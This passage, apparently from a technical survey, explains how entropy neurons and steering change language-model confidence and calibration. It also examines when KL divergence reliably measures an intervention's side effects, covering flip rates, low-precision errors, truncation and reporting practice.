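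Researchers studying GPT-2 found neurons in its last layer that had large weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. They named them entropy neurons because raising their activations changed the entropy of the output more than raising those of other neurons did. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) later explained how these neurons work. In GPT-2 small, the output matrix maps about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions to nearly zero, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions.

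To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated neurons and measured the change in loss, first normally and then with the normalisation scale held fixed. Fixing the scale removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons, and most of it for some of them, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They also found similar neurons in several other model families, including the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2.

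Direct logit attribution is a common shortcut for estimating a component's contribution to each logit without rerunning the model. It would show almost no effect for an entropy neuron because it treats the normalisation scale as fixed. A logit difference or KL divergence computed from a full run would show the change.

Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which change confidence by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. This moves the output distribution towards or away from overall token frequencies, which a model's predictions tend to resemble when it is unsure. Unlike a uniform rescaling, it can change how the tokens rank.

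### Removing the normalisation layers

If entropy neurons work through normalisation, they should stop working without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-2 models in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the standard deviation in each normalisation layer with a fixed number, one layer at a time, and fine-tuned the model along the way so it could adapt.

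In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons lowered entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only about 0.1%. The effect was similar but smaller in a control model that was fine-tuned with normalisation left in place. In the model without normalisation, ablating the same neurons changed neither measure, even though they still had large weights and still wrote into directions that the output matrix maps to almost zero. This is strong evidence that the neurons affect entropy through normalisation.

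The neurons can have a substantial effect on individual tokens even though the average loss changes little. Stolfo and colleagues found that neurons that lower confidence increase the loss when the model is right and reduce it when the model is wrong. These effects can cancel when the loss is averaged over tokens.

The models without normalisation were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and ECE rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first ECE as 0.0019, but its confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020.) Removing the entropy neurons' effect can't explain all of the difference between the models. When Baroni and colleagues ablated these neurons in the fine-tuned control version of GPT-2 Small, its entropy matched that of the version without normalisation, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

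Lower entropy does not always mean worse calibration. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the entropy of GPT-2 XL from 2.396 to 2.358 but left its ECE at 0.022. GPT-2 XL was also an exception to the main result, since ablating its first three entropy neurons reportedly moved its confidence in the opposite direction from that of the smaller models.

### When the answer changes after all

Entropy neurons only approximate a uniform rescaling, so ablating them occasionally changes the answer. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) gave models a false statement followed by the same sentence with its last word missing, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". It checked whether the model copied "Italy", gave the answer it had learned in training or wrote something else.

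In Phi-1.5, a model with about 1.3 billion parameters, ablating 12 entropy neurons switched 0.4% of the answers learned in training to the copied answer, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Where the model had originally given neither answer, 2.5% switched to the copied one, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. A uniform rescaling cannot change which token ranks first, so these flips probably come from the small part of the neurons' output that the unembedding matrix passes on to the token scores. The flips are rare enough that they could easily go unnoticed in average accuracy.

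The effect on entropy is more consistent. *INTRYGUE* (2026), a study of uncertainty in models that answer from retrieved documents, ablated 30 entropy neurons in each of three models. This lowered the entropy of the models' answers to questions about a passage, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer had almost no effect.

### Changing the calibration of answer probabilities

Entropy neurons change confidence whether or not the model is right. To improve calibration question by question, an intervention needs information about which answers are likely to be correct. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, trained a small network to estimate an error for each option in a multiple-choice question from the activations of three 7-billion-parameter models. The error is the ideal probability (1 for the right option, 0 for the others)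 minus the probability the model gave. CORAL multiplies these estimates by a strength setting, adds them to the options' probabilities and rescales the results to sum to one.

On average, CORAL lowered ECE by about 50% and raised accuracy by 10%. On four tests not used for training, ECE fell by 49% and accuracy rose by 14%. Miao and colleagues tried strengths from 0.25 to 3 and found that 1 gave the best and most consistent results. This makes sense because, if the estimated gaps were exact, a strength of 1 would move every option to its ideal probability and a higher strength would overshoot.

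CORAL changes many answers as well as confidence, as the rise in accuracy shows. It is also closer to correcting the output than to ordinary steering, because its formula adjusts the options' probabilities instead of the activations. Like other renormalised option scores, its scores cannot show probability leakage.

Editing a model can make its confidence less useful without changing its accuracy. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on facts the edits did not target. Each test gave the model a passage that agreed or disagreed with its answer from memory. The score was the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the passage's answer and the answer from memory.

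After editing with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, accuracy on MMLU was unchanged at 62.75%, but the scores were 36% less spread out when the passage was false. Shrinking all scores by the same factor could also have caused that. Anand therefore ranked decisions by the size of the score and measured the error rate as the model answered more of them, starting with the most confident. The area under the resulting curve does not change when all scores shrink by the same factor. The area rose by 0.107 after editing, compared with 0.005 after random weight changes of the same size.

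The edits had therefore changed both how confident the model was and which decisions it was confident about. Anand reports that the error rate among the most confident quarter of decisions rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. The edits also damaged the model more generally, raising its perplexity from 9.8 to 29.0, a change that MMLU did not detect.

A model can also become less certain of an edited fact as further edits accumulate. *CaseEdit* (2025), which edits common-sense facts into small models, found this by tracking the probabilities of five answer options.

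Editing can also set confidence on purpose. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) gives a model the answers that people offer to a question and tries to make it produce each answer as often as people do. The paper notes that an ordinary edit is the special case in which one answer has a target probability of 1. Calibration here means agreement with people's answers, which may be wrong.

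### Steering the confidence a model states

When a model writes "I am 90% sure", that statement is itself generated text and need not follow from the probability of the model's answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* distinguishes two possible sources of the stated confidence, the signals that produced the answer and separate signals that are only correlated with them.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had the model answer a question and then, in a second step, rate its confidence in that answer from 0 to 99. They intervened only in the second step, so the answer and its probability could not change.

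To find the components responsible, they used an answer-token score, the average logit of six high numbers minus the average logit of six low ones. They collected cases in which the model was confident in a wrong answer but much less confident when they replaced that answer with the right one. They used the activations in these cases to calculate a direction for each of the ten most important components, then subtracted it while the model stated its confidence. The table shows how ECE changed with the strength of steering. The models are Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and PopQA and NQOpen test factual knowledge without answer options.

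| Model and test | No steering | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.245 | 0.111 | 0.145 | 0.170 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.295 | 0.141 | 0.103 | 0.201 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.250 | 0.196 | 0.188 | 0.217 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.338 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.031 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.318 | 0.145 | 0.088 | 0.089 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.087 | 0.074 |

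In five of the six cases, calibration was best at a strength of 0.5 or 0.6 and got worse beyond that, though only slightly for Llama. In the sixth, Llama on MMLU, calibration was still improving at 0.8. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, improved from 0.647 to 0.068 on PopQA at a strength of 0.6, the highest strength reported for it.

Mean ablation of the ten components was less reliable than steering. It cut Llama's ECE by 97% on PopQA but by only 3% on MMLU.

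The best setting sometimes depended on the calibration measure. For Llama on PopQA, raising the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 cut ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Stated confidence moved closer to accuracy on average but became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that was right 20% of the time and always stated 20% confidence would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16.

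A further test suggests that the components make the model confident in whatever it has said, rather than detecting errors. Replacing Qwen's wrong answer with the correct one lowered the answer-token score by 8.50, but replacing it with another plausible wrong answer lowered it by 7.71. If so, steering the components would reduce overconfidence generally, which helps models that are usually too confident.

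Simple corrections to the stated numbers often worked at least as well as steering. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to accuracy, gave Llama an ECE of 0.008 on PopQA and 0.036 on NQOpen, compared with 0.020 and 0.088 for the best steering. The comparison slightly favours steering, because Zhao and colleagues fitted the curve on half of the data and tested it on the other half, but chose the best steering strength using results on the full dataset. They present steering as evidence about the mechanism and do not claim that it outperforms existing corrections.

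### Token probabilities and stated confidence compared

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, measured both kinds of confidence on mathematics problems. They trained a probe to estimate from the model's activations how likely the model was to solve each problem. They then steered the model's stated confidence towards that estimate, varying the steering strength by problem. The table gives ECE on a scale from 0 to 1.

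| Model | Token probability | Stated confidence | Stated, after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.684 | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.735 | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The token probabilities were far too high, possibly because a final answer is easy to predict once the model has written out a solution, even a wrong one. Steering the stated confidence did not correct them. Much of the improvement came from the probe, which supplied the estimate that the model was steered to state.

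The models solved the problems in a separate run, so steering could not affect their solutions. When Miao and Ungar had a model solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same reply, stronger steering of the confidence also lowered the model's accuracy. Steering stated confidence can therefore change the answer if the model gives both in one reply.

Changing a model's confidence can also change whether it answers. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B four answer options and a fifth for declining to answer. The model declined 66.5% of the questions when steered towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% and 53.7%, respectively. A score that compared only the four answer options would have missed most of this effect.

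The steering vector may have directly affected the decision to decline, because the researchers built it by contrasting questions where the best option led the fifth option by a wide margin with questions where the lead was narrow. Using a statistical analysis, they attributed about two thirds of the effect to a shift in probability between the real options and the fifth, and about a quarter to a change in how readily the model declined at a given level of confidence.

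In the same study, stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it still helped predict when the models would decline. This is consistent with the results on mathematics problems, which concern calibration, because a badly calibrated measure can still rank answers well. The tasks also differed. Kumaran and colleagues scored a single option number and had already applied temperature scaling to its probability.

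## How much divergence matters, and when is the number unreliable?

No single value of KL divergence separates harmless interventions from harmful ones. At one position, a small enough divergence guarantees that the most probable token stays the same, but the limit depends on that token's lead over the second most probable one, and above the limit the top token may or may not change. Studies of compressed models, which have compared divergence with behaviour most closely, show that KL divergence tracks how many outputs change but not whether they improve. Rounding, truncation or averaging can also make the number misleading.

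### When the most probable token cannot change

Total variation distance is the total amount of probability that an intervention moves between tokens. If it is less than half the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens before the intervention, the most probable token cannot change. For another token to overtake it, the top token's loss and the other token's gain must add up to at least the gap, and neither can exceed the total variation distance. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, proved this bound and found that it held at each of 2.76 million positions where compression had changed the top token.

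By Pinsker's inequality, KL divergence is at least twice the square of total variation distance, so a KL divergence below g²/2 keeps total variation distance below g/2.

In the five-token example, "Mary" has a probability of 0.60 and "the" has 0.20, so the lead g is 0.40. "Mary" is certain to remain the most likely token if total variation distance is below 0.20 or KL divergence is below 0.08 nats. The total variation limit is exact, since moving 0.20 from "Mary" to "the" produces a tie. The KL limit is slightly lower than necessary, because removing the lead requires a divergence of at least 0.105 nats.

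The limit is proportional to the square of the gap, so if the two leading tokens were 0.02 apart, the guarantee would hold only for divergences up to 0.0002 nats.

The converse does not hold, as the table shows for five changes to the same distribution. In the last change, the probability of "Mary" rises to 0.95 and the probabilities of all other tokens shrink in proportion.

| Change | Total variation | KL divergence | Top token changes? |
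|---|---|---|---|
| Logits halved | 0.21 | 0.107 | No |
| Leak | 0.33 | 0.227 | Yes |
| Reshuffle | 0.16 | 0.258 | No |
| Reversal | 0.30 | 0.308 | Yes |
| "Mary" rises to 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.556 | No |

The largest divergence here comes from a change that makes the model more certain of the same answer. The reshuffle also exceeds the KL limit of 0.08, but its total variation distance is below 0.20, so the original bound still guarantees that "Mary" remains the most likely answer.

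The guarantee applies to one position at a time. Felicio derives a weaker bound for an average over many positions. For any threshold h, the share of positions where the top token changes is at most the share with a gap below h, plus twice the mean total variation distance divided by h. If 5% of positions have a gap below 0.2 and the mean total variation distance is 0.01, at most 15% of the top tokens can change. The actual share is usually much lower. In the study's compressed models, it was typically only 16% of the bound.

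### Steady accuracy, changed answers

Compression reduces the memory or compute needed to run a model, for example by storing its weights with fewer bits (quantisation) or setting some to zero (pruning). The compressed model is supposed to behave like the original, so any divergence is an unwanted side effect.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) showed that accuracy misses many of these side effects. Across six kinds of quantisation and seven tests, accuracy changed by no more than about 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another as well would have raised the number of flips on MMLU by 43%.

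Accuracy stayed steady because about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. When Llama2-70b answered an MMLU question correctly, its top option led the next by an average of 0.758 in probability, compared with 0.434 when it was wrong. Its wrong answers were therefore more easily changed. One kind of 4-bit quantisation changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. With four options, a wrong answer that changes has roughly a one-in-three chance of becoming right.

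KL divergence, by contrast, closely tracked the number of flips, with a rank correlation of 0.981 across compressed models on MMLU. This is a good reason to measure divergence, but a rank correlation doesn't show how many flips a given divergence implies.

### From divergence to changed tokens

Felicio estimated this conversion from 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. The perturbations included several kinds of quantisation and pruning, layer removal, and random noise added to the weights. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text under teacher forcing and recorded the flip rate, here the share of positions where the most probable token changed.

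The flip rate was almost equal to the mean total variation distance. The median ratio between them was 1.05, and the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. A mean total variation distance of 0.03 would therefore suggest that about 3% of top tokens had changed.

The relation with KL divergence follows a square root:

flip rate ≈ κ · √(mean KL divergence)

A small perturbation shifts the margin between the two leading tokens in proportion to its size, so the number of near-ties it reverses is also proportional to its size. KL divergence grows with the square of the perturbation's size.

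The factor κ ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across the 54 combinations of model and text, so a mean divergence of 0.01 nats could mean that 1.3% of top tokens had changed, or 5.7%. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding noise to the weights of six models left benchmark accuracy at its original level as long as KL divergence was below 0.01. That limit may be acceptable for preserving accuracy, but not for an experimenter who needs the outputs to stay the same.

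Much of the variation in κ arises because researchers average KL divergence over positions before taking the square root. Suppose every position in one text diverges by 0.01 nats, while in another 1% of positions diverge by 1 nat and the rest don't change. Both texts average 0.01 nats, but the second can have flips at no more than 1% of its positions. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most tokens were nearly certain and a few accounted for most of the divergence, so there were fewer flips than in ordinary prose at the same average KL divergence.

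When Felicio compared copies of one model on one text, KL divergence misordered only 0.2% of pairs by flip rate, counting pairs whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. For pairs from different models and texts, it misordered 10.8%, compared with 1.3% for total variation distance. Comparing KL values from two papers is therefore much riskier than comparing two values in the same table. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) already uses total variation distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence to evaluate quantised models.

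The square-root relation held for divergences from 0.001 to about 0.25 nats. At higher divergences, it increasingly underestimated the number of flips, and it failed with 2-bit weights because almost every top token changed. Even then, total variation distance stayed within about 25% of its usual ratio.

New text also caused problems for KL divergence. Felicio registered predictions before testing eight of the models on Python code. The ratio of flips to total variation distance stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight. Different compression methods no longer followed the same KL curve for any of them, but the test was strict, and most of the original results would have failed it too. In a later test on three new models, the flip-to-distance ratio fell to 0.91 for one of them on code, so it isn't constant.

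### More changed answers, but better or worse?

Even an exact count of changed tokens would not show how the changes affect accuracy. Felicio compared two pruning methods on Gemma-3-4B that both caused a divergence of 0.10 nats on GSM8K, with almost the same flip rate. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points and the other raised it by 4.8.

In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested 28 quantised versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B. They measured each version's KL divergence from the original model on Wikipedia text and its scores on benchmarks that included coding, mathematics and following instructions. Across all versions, higher divergence went with lower scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither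 was statistically significant.

They explain this with a formula that separates the number of changes from their direction. If v is the number of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right, f is the share of these that the compressed model gets right, and N is the total number of questions, then

compressed score = original score + v · (2f − 1) / N

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers change between right and wrong. If half of the changes are improvements, the score stays the same. If only 40% are, the score falls by 2 percentage points. Among the versions closest to the original, KL divergence correlated with v at 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. Its correlations with f were −0.14 and −0.41, neither significant. In badly damaged models, most changes were for the worse, so divergence predicted quality across the full range.

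The evidence that there is no correlation at all is weaker than it looks. Nikolić and colleagues chose the cutoff for "close to the original" partly so that the correlation below it would not be significant. They also found no significant correlation (−0.07 and −0.23) among versions that kept at least 99% of the original score, but these groups contained only 18 and 22 models, and selecting models with nearly equal scores tends to weaken correlations.

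A test on individual prompts avoids that problem. The researchers compared one quantised version of Qwen with each of five others on coding problems that exactly one of the two solved. Lower divergence did not predict success, as the version with less divergence solved the problem in only 42.3% to 49.4% of cases, slightly worse than chance. Code may be an especially hard case for KL divergence, since many different programs can solve the same problem.

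### What carries over to steering and editing

The guarantee for the top token carries over to interventions other than compression because it is a mathematical fact about any two distributions. The formula for scores is also exact for any test where each answer is either right or wrong. The fitted relations between divergence and flips may not carry over, because they depend on how compression tends to disturb a model.

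Compression behaves much like random noise. Felicio found that it reduced the leading token's narrow margins about as often as it increased them (50.4% of shifts were reductions). A steering vector, however, is meant to push in one direction. If it reduced every narrow margin instead of half of them, the same derivation would predict about twice as many flips. If it only changed the model's confidence, as the entropy neurons do, it could produce a large total variation distance and no flips. Felicio did not test steering or factual edits, and warns that the relations need checking before applying them to fine-tuned models or adapters.

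Some published editing results allow a rough check of the square-root relationship between divergence and flip rate. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT changed the top token on 23.2% of the neighbouring prompts, with a divergence of 0.43 nats. The ratio of the flip rate to the square root of the divergence is therefore 0.35. The ratio is 0.36 for both AlphaEdit and PMET, although PMET's divergence was almost three times MEMIT's. Across these three methods, the flip rate is roughly proportional to the square root of the divergence, even outside the range where Felicio found this relationship to hold.

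Of the four methods, only WISE does not follow it. Its ratio is just 0.08, possibly because its divergence came from a few badly disturbed prompts. A conversion factor fitted to some editing methods can therefore fail badly for another.

KL divergence also doesn't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones when the intervention is steering. Researchers would need to measure how often the changes help or hurt, because a vector that improves honesty and one that reduces it should have very different values of f.

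### Zero probabilities

In theory, softmax never gives a token exactly zero probability, but computers round very small numbers to zero, and a single zero can make KL divergence infinite. FP16, a 16-bit number format, rounds probabilities below about 0.00000003 to zero. If the model is almost certain of one token, a token with a logit about 17 lower reaches that level.

*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often zero probabilities make the computed divergence infinite when comparing a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 8-bit versions of itself. About 38% of the FP16 probabilities were exactly zero, so a standard PyTorch function returned an infinite divergence for more than 97% of the tokens. Wu and colleagues ran into the same problem when searching for circuits in Pythia-160M, even with more precise number formats.

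Computing log-probabilities directly from the logits avoids these zeros, but it does not help when the zeros are deliberate, as when a service samples only from the k most probable tokens. If one copy of a model keeps the top 20 tokens and another keeps the top 30, the KL divergence from the second to the first is infinite, even though their outputs may rarely differ. Adding a small constant to every probability makes the divergence finite but dependent on the constant.

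Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, recommend total variation distance in such cases because it never exceeds 1. Its drawback is that, unlike KL divergence, it can't be calculated for complete replies by adding up the distances at each token. They show how to estimate it by sampling replies and comparing each reply's probability under the two models.

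### Small values in low precision

Rounding also corrupts small, finite divergences. Suppose two equally likely tokens move from 0.5 each to 0.501 and 0.499. Their contributions to the KL divergence are −0.000999 and +0.001001, which nearly cancel, leaving 0.000002. Near these tokens' log-probabilities, FP16 values are about 0.0005 apart. Rounding one log-probability can therefore change its contribution by up to about 0.00012, roughly 60 times the correct total. The computed divergence may even be negative, although the true value cannot be. Many programmers replace negative results with zero, but this only hides the error, and many of the positive results are wrong too.

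This matters for circuit discovery because removing a single connection usually changes the output very little. Yang and colleagues removed connections one at a time and compared the KL scores from a standard circuit-discovery library with accurate values computed from the same logits. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative or off by more than 10%. The table also shows how many of the 1,000 most important connections each calculation identified correctly. FP32 is a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits, and FP16 has about three.

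| Task and model | Wrong, FP32 | Wrong, FP16 | Top 1,000 found, FP32 | Top 1,000 found, FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 19.3% | 81.4% | 100% | 96.3% |
| Later year, GPT-2 small | 45.8% | 6.8% | 100% | 69.8% |
| Docstring, four-layer model | 2.4% | 54.2% | 100% | 95.9% |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 medium | 58.8% | 81.1% | 100% | 37.5% |

In FP32, the errors were almost all in scores below about 0.000001, so they did not affect which connections ranked highest, though they could change which minor ones pass a very low threshold. In FP16, the errors also affected the important connections. On the year task, only 6.8% of scores were wrong but the library missed 30% of the top 1,000, so the share of wrong scores is a poor guide to this damage.

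Yang and colleagues fix the problem by rewriting the formula so that nothing has to cancel between tokens:

D(P||Q) = Σ [P(t) · log (P(t) / Q(t)) − P(t) + Q(t)]

The two extra terms add up to zero over the whole vocabulary because both distributions sum to one, so they make every bracket zero or positive without changing the total. The code also has to calculate each log ratio from differences between the original and changed logits, because rounded probabilities no longer contain the necessary information. With this method, no FP32 scores in the table were wrong, and at most 0.02% of the FP16 scores were.

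Library settings can also cause errors. By default, PyTorch's KL loss function averages over vocabulary entries as well as positions, which could explain results that are tens of thousands of times too small, like the neighbourhood KL values discussed earlier. In FP16, this average can also round to zero. For one 8-bit model, Yang and colleagues got anything from 0 to 58% of the true value, depending on how many positions they processed at once.

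### Differences between runs of the same model

Even an accurate formula also measures differences in the logits that the intervention did not cause. For example, a model should give identical outputs whether it processes the whole text at once or token by token with stored intermediate results. Yang and colleagues found true divergences between these two methods of about 0.00000000008 nats in FP32, 0.00002 in FP16 and 0.0011 in BF16, another common 16-bit format. An off-target effect of 0.001 nats would therefore be hard to distinguish from rounding noise in BF16.

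Price and colleagues found that running other requests alongside a query can also change the probabilities a model returns. Repeating each query and averaging the results let them distinguish real differences between the distributions from two software versions from random variation. In an intervention study, comparing two runs of the unmodified model gives a simple estimate of this noise.

### Instability when the answer is nearly certain

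Suppose a model can answer only "Yes" or "No" and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9999. If an intervention lowers that probability to 0.01, the KL divergence is 4.6 nats. If the intervention lowers it to 0.0001, the divergence is 9.2 nats. In both cases the model now almost always answers "No", and the total variation distance is nearly the same (0.990 and 0.9998), but the second result counts twice as much in an average KL divergence.

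Jia, Benton and Easley encountered this kind of instability in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) when testing whether models base their answers on their written reasoning. They blocked the answer tokens from attending to the prompt, so the prompt could influence the answer only through the reasoning, and measured the KL divergence from the normal answer distribution. A large divergence was supposed to mean that the model had bypassed its reasoning. In a model trained to repair code, whose answers were often nearly certain, the divergence depended strongly on the entropy of the answer but did not consistently rise or fall with it.

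As an alternative, they calculated how sensitive the answer's loss was to small changes in each input token, and what share of that sensitivity came from the prompt. This measure varied much more smoothly with entropy. It requires access to the model's weights and describes only the effect of very small changes, so it cannot replace a divergence for measuring how much a particular intervention changed the output.

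A related test blocked the answer from attending to the reasoning instead. The resulting KL divergence ranked two models in the wrong order, judged by how often each acknowledged in its reasoning that a hint had influenced its answer (89.4% and 54.3% of the time). The sensitivity measures ranked them correctly. Two models are too few to establish which measure is better in general, but the result shows that a significant difference in KL divergence can give the wrong ranking.

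### Keeping only the top 100 tokens

Some studies calculate KL divergence over only the most probable tokens. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the top 100 logits to check how closely a simplified replacement reproduced each of four Qwen models, and found average divergences between 0.0004 and 0.0026 nats. How much divergence this method leaves out depends on how the probabilities of the other tokens change.

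The riskiest option is to drop the tokens outside the top set and rescale the rest to sum to one. Suppose the original model's top 100 tokens hold 0.95 of the probability, and an intervention halves the probability of each, moving the remainder to tokens outside the set. The truncated divergence is zero, while the true divergence is at least 0.54 nats. In the three-term split, this method keeps only the answer term, with the top 100 tokens as the answer set. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) likewise describes truncated divergence in training as a different objective, not a version of the full one that takes less compute.

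Combining all the remaining tokens into one "other" category is much safer and also preserves the mass term. Felicio kept the top 64 tokens separate and combined the rest, and the full KL divergence was typically only 0.3% higher than this estimate. The method still misses changes among the combined tokens.

Nikolić and colleagues also tried keeping each model's own top tokens and rescaling their probabilities. If one of the original model's top tokens is missing from the changed model's list, they set its log-probability in the changed model to −10. A missing token with a rescaled probability of 0.2 in the original then adds 1.68 nats to the divergence, whatever its actual probability in the changed model. This method reveals some of the changes that simple rescaling hides, but the size of the result depends on the choice of −10.

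The tail of the distribution sometimes matters. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) kept the top 100 logits of four models exactly and approximated the rest with a simple curve. The average divergence between the real and approximate distributions was 0.060 to 0.085 nats. With the top 500 kept exactly, it was still 0.019 to 0.030 nats, which is larger than many side effects that researchers want to measure.

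*Focus on the Core* (2026) shows that leaving tokens out of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, without rescaling the remaining probabilities, changes the result by at most 0.693 times the omitted tokens' total probability, averaged over the two distributions. If that average is 0.05, the error is at most 0.035 nats. KL divergence has no such limit, because a single omitted token can contribute any amount if its probability after the intervention is small enough.

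Truncation saves storage, but not necessarily time. For Qwen3.6's vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, Nikolić and colleagues needed about 485 kilobytes to store one full distribution and 480 bytes for the top 60 tokens. But in *JuDi* (2026), the full calculation ran 1.8 times as fast as the fastest truncated one, because finding the top tokens took longer than adding up all the terms.

### Averages that hide a few badly changed prompts

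A mean divergence of 0.05 nats could come from every prompt diverging by 0.05, or from 1% of prompts diverging by 5 nats and the rest not changing at all. If the leading token on every prompt is ahead by 0.40, the limit is 0.08 nats, and the guarantee holds for every prompt in the first case. In the second, the model may have become useless on one prompt in a hundred, even though the mean is below the limit in both cases.

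Reporting the median and a high percentile, such as the 99th, reveals the difference. So does reporting the flip rate and listing the prompts with the largest divergence for a researcher to read. These additions describe the change better but do not show whether it is good or bad. Nikolić and colleagues tried the mean, the median, and the 90th and 99th percentiles, and found that none predicted benchmark scores among the versions closest to the original.

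### What makes a KL figure reproducible

*SHq* (2026), a paper on quantisation, describes its KL figures unusually completely. KL is measured in thousandths of a nat from the original model to the quantised one, over the full vocabulary, and averaged over the first 500,000 tokens of the evaluation text. Both models compute the final logits and softmax in FP32, and the Llama models receive a special token at the start of each passage. The researchers estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the 245 passages. They do not interpret differences below about 3% between single models, because one of the quantisation methods gives slightly different results on different hardware.

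For an intervention on a language model, another researcher would need the following details to reproduce a KL figure:

- **The two distributions and their order.** Studies differ in both, as described earlier.
- **The text and the positions.** This includes who or what wrote the text, whether the study used teacher forcing, and whether the average covers the prompt, the reply or only the answer token. Any special tokens and chat formatting also belong here.
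- **The tokens included.** If the calculation leaves some out, the study should give the number kept, which model's ranking it used and what happened to the remaining probability.
- **The units and the averaging.** *Accuracy is Not Enough* reports Jensen–Shannon divergence on a scale that ends at 1, which implies logarithms to base 2, whereas the maximum in nats is 0.693. A KL figure should be a sum over the vocabulary, and the study should state whether it then averaged over tokens or over prompts, since averaging over tokens gives long texts more weight.
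- **The arithmetic.** The number format matters for the model, the logits and the divergence itself, as do the formula or library function and any rule for handling zeros or negative values. Flip rates need this information too. With BF16 logits, Felicio found that the two leading tokens were exactly tied at a median of 1.16% of positions, so a flip there could be an accident of rounding.
- **The uncertainty and the noise.** Resampling should use whole prompts or passages, because neighbouring tokens are not independent. The divergence between two runs of the unmodified model shows how small an effect the study could have detected.
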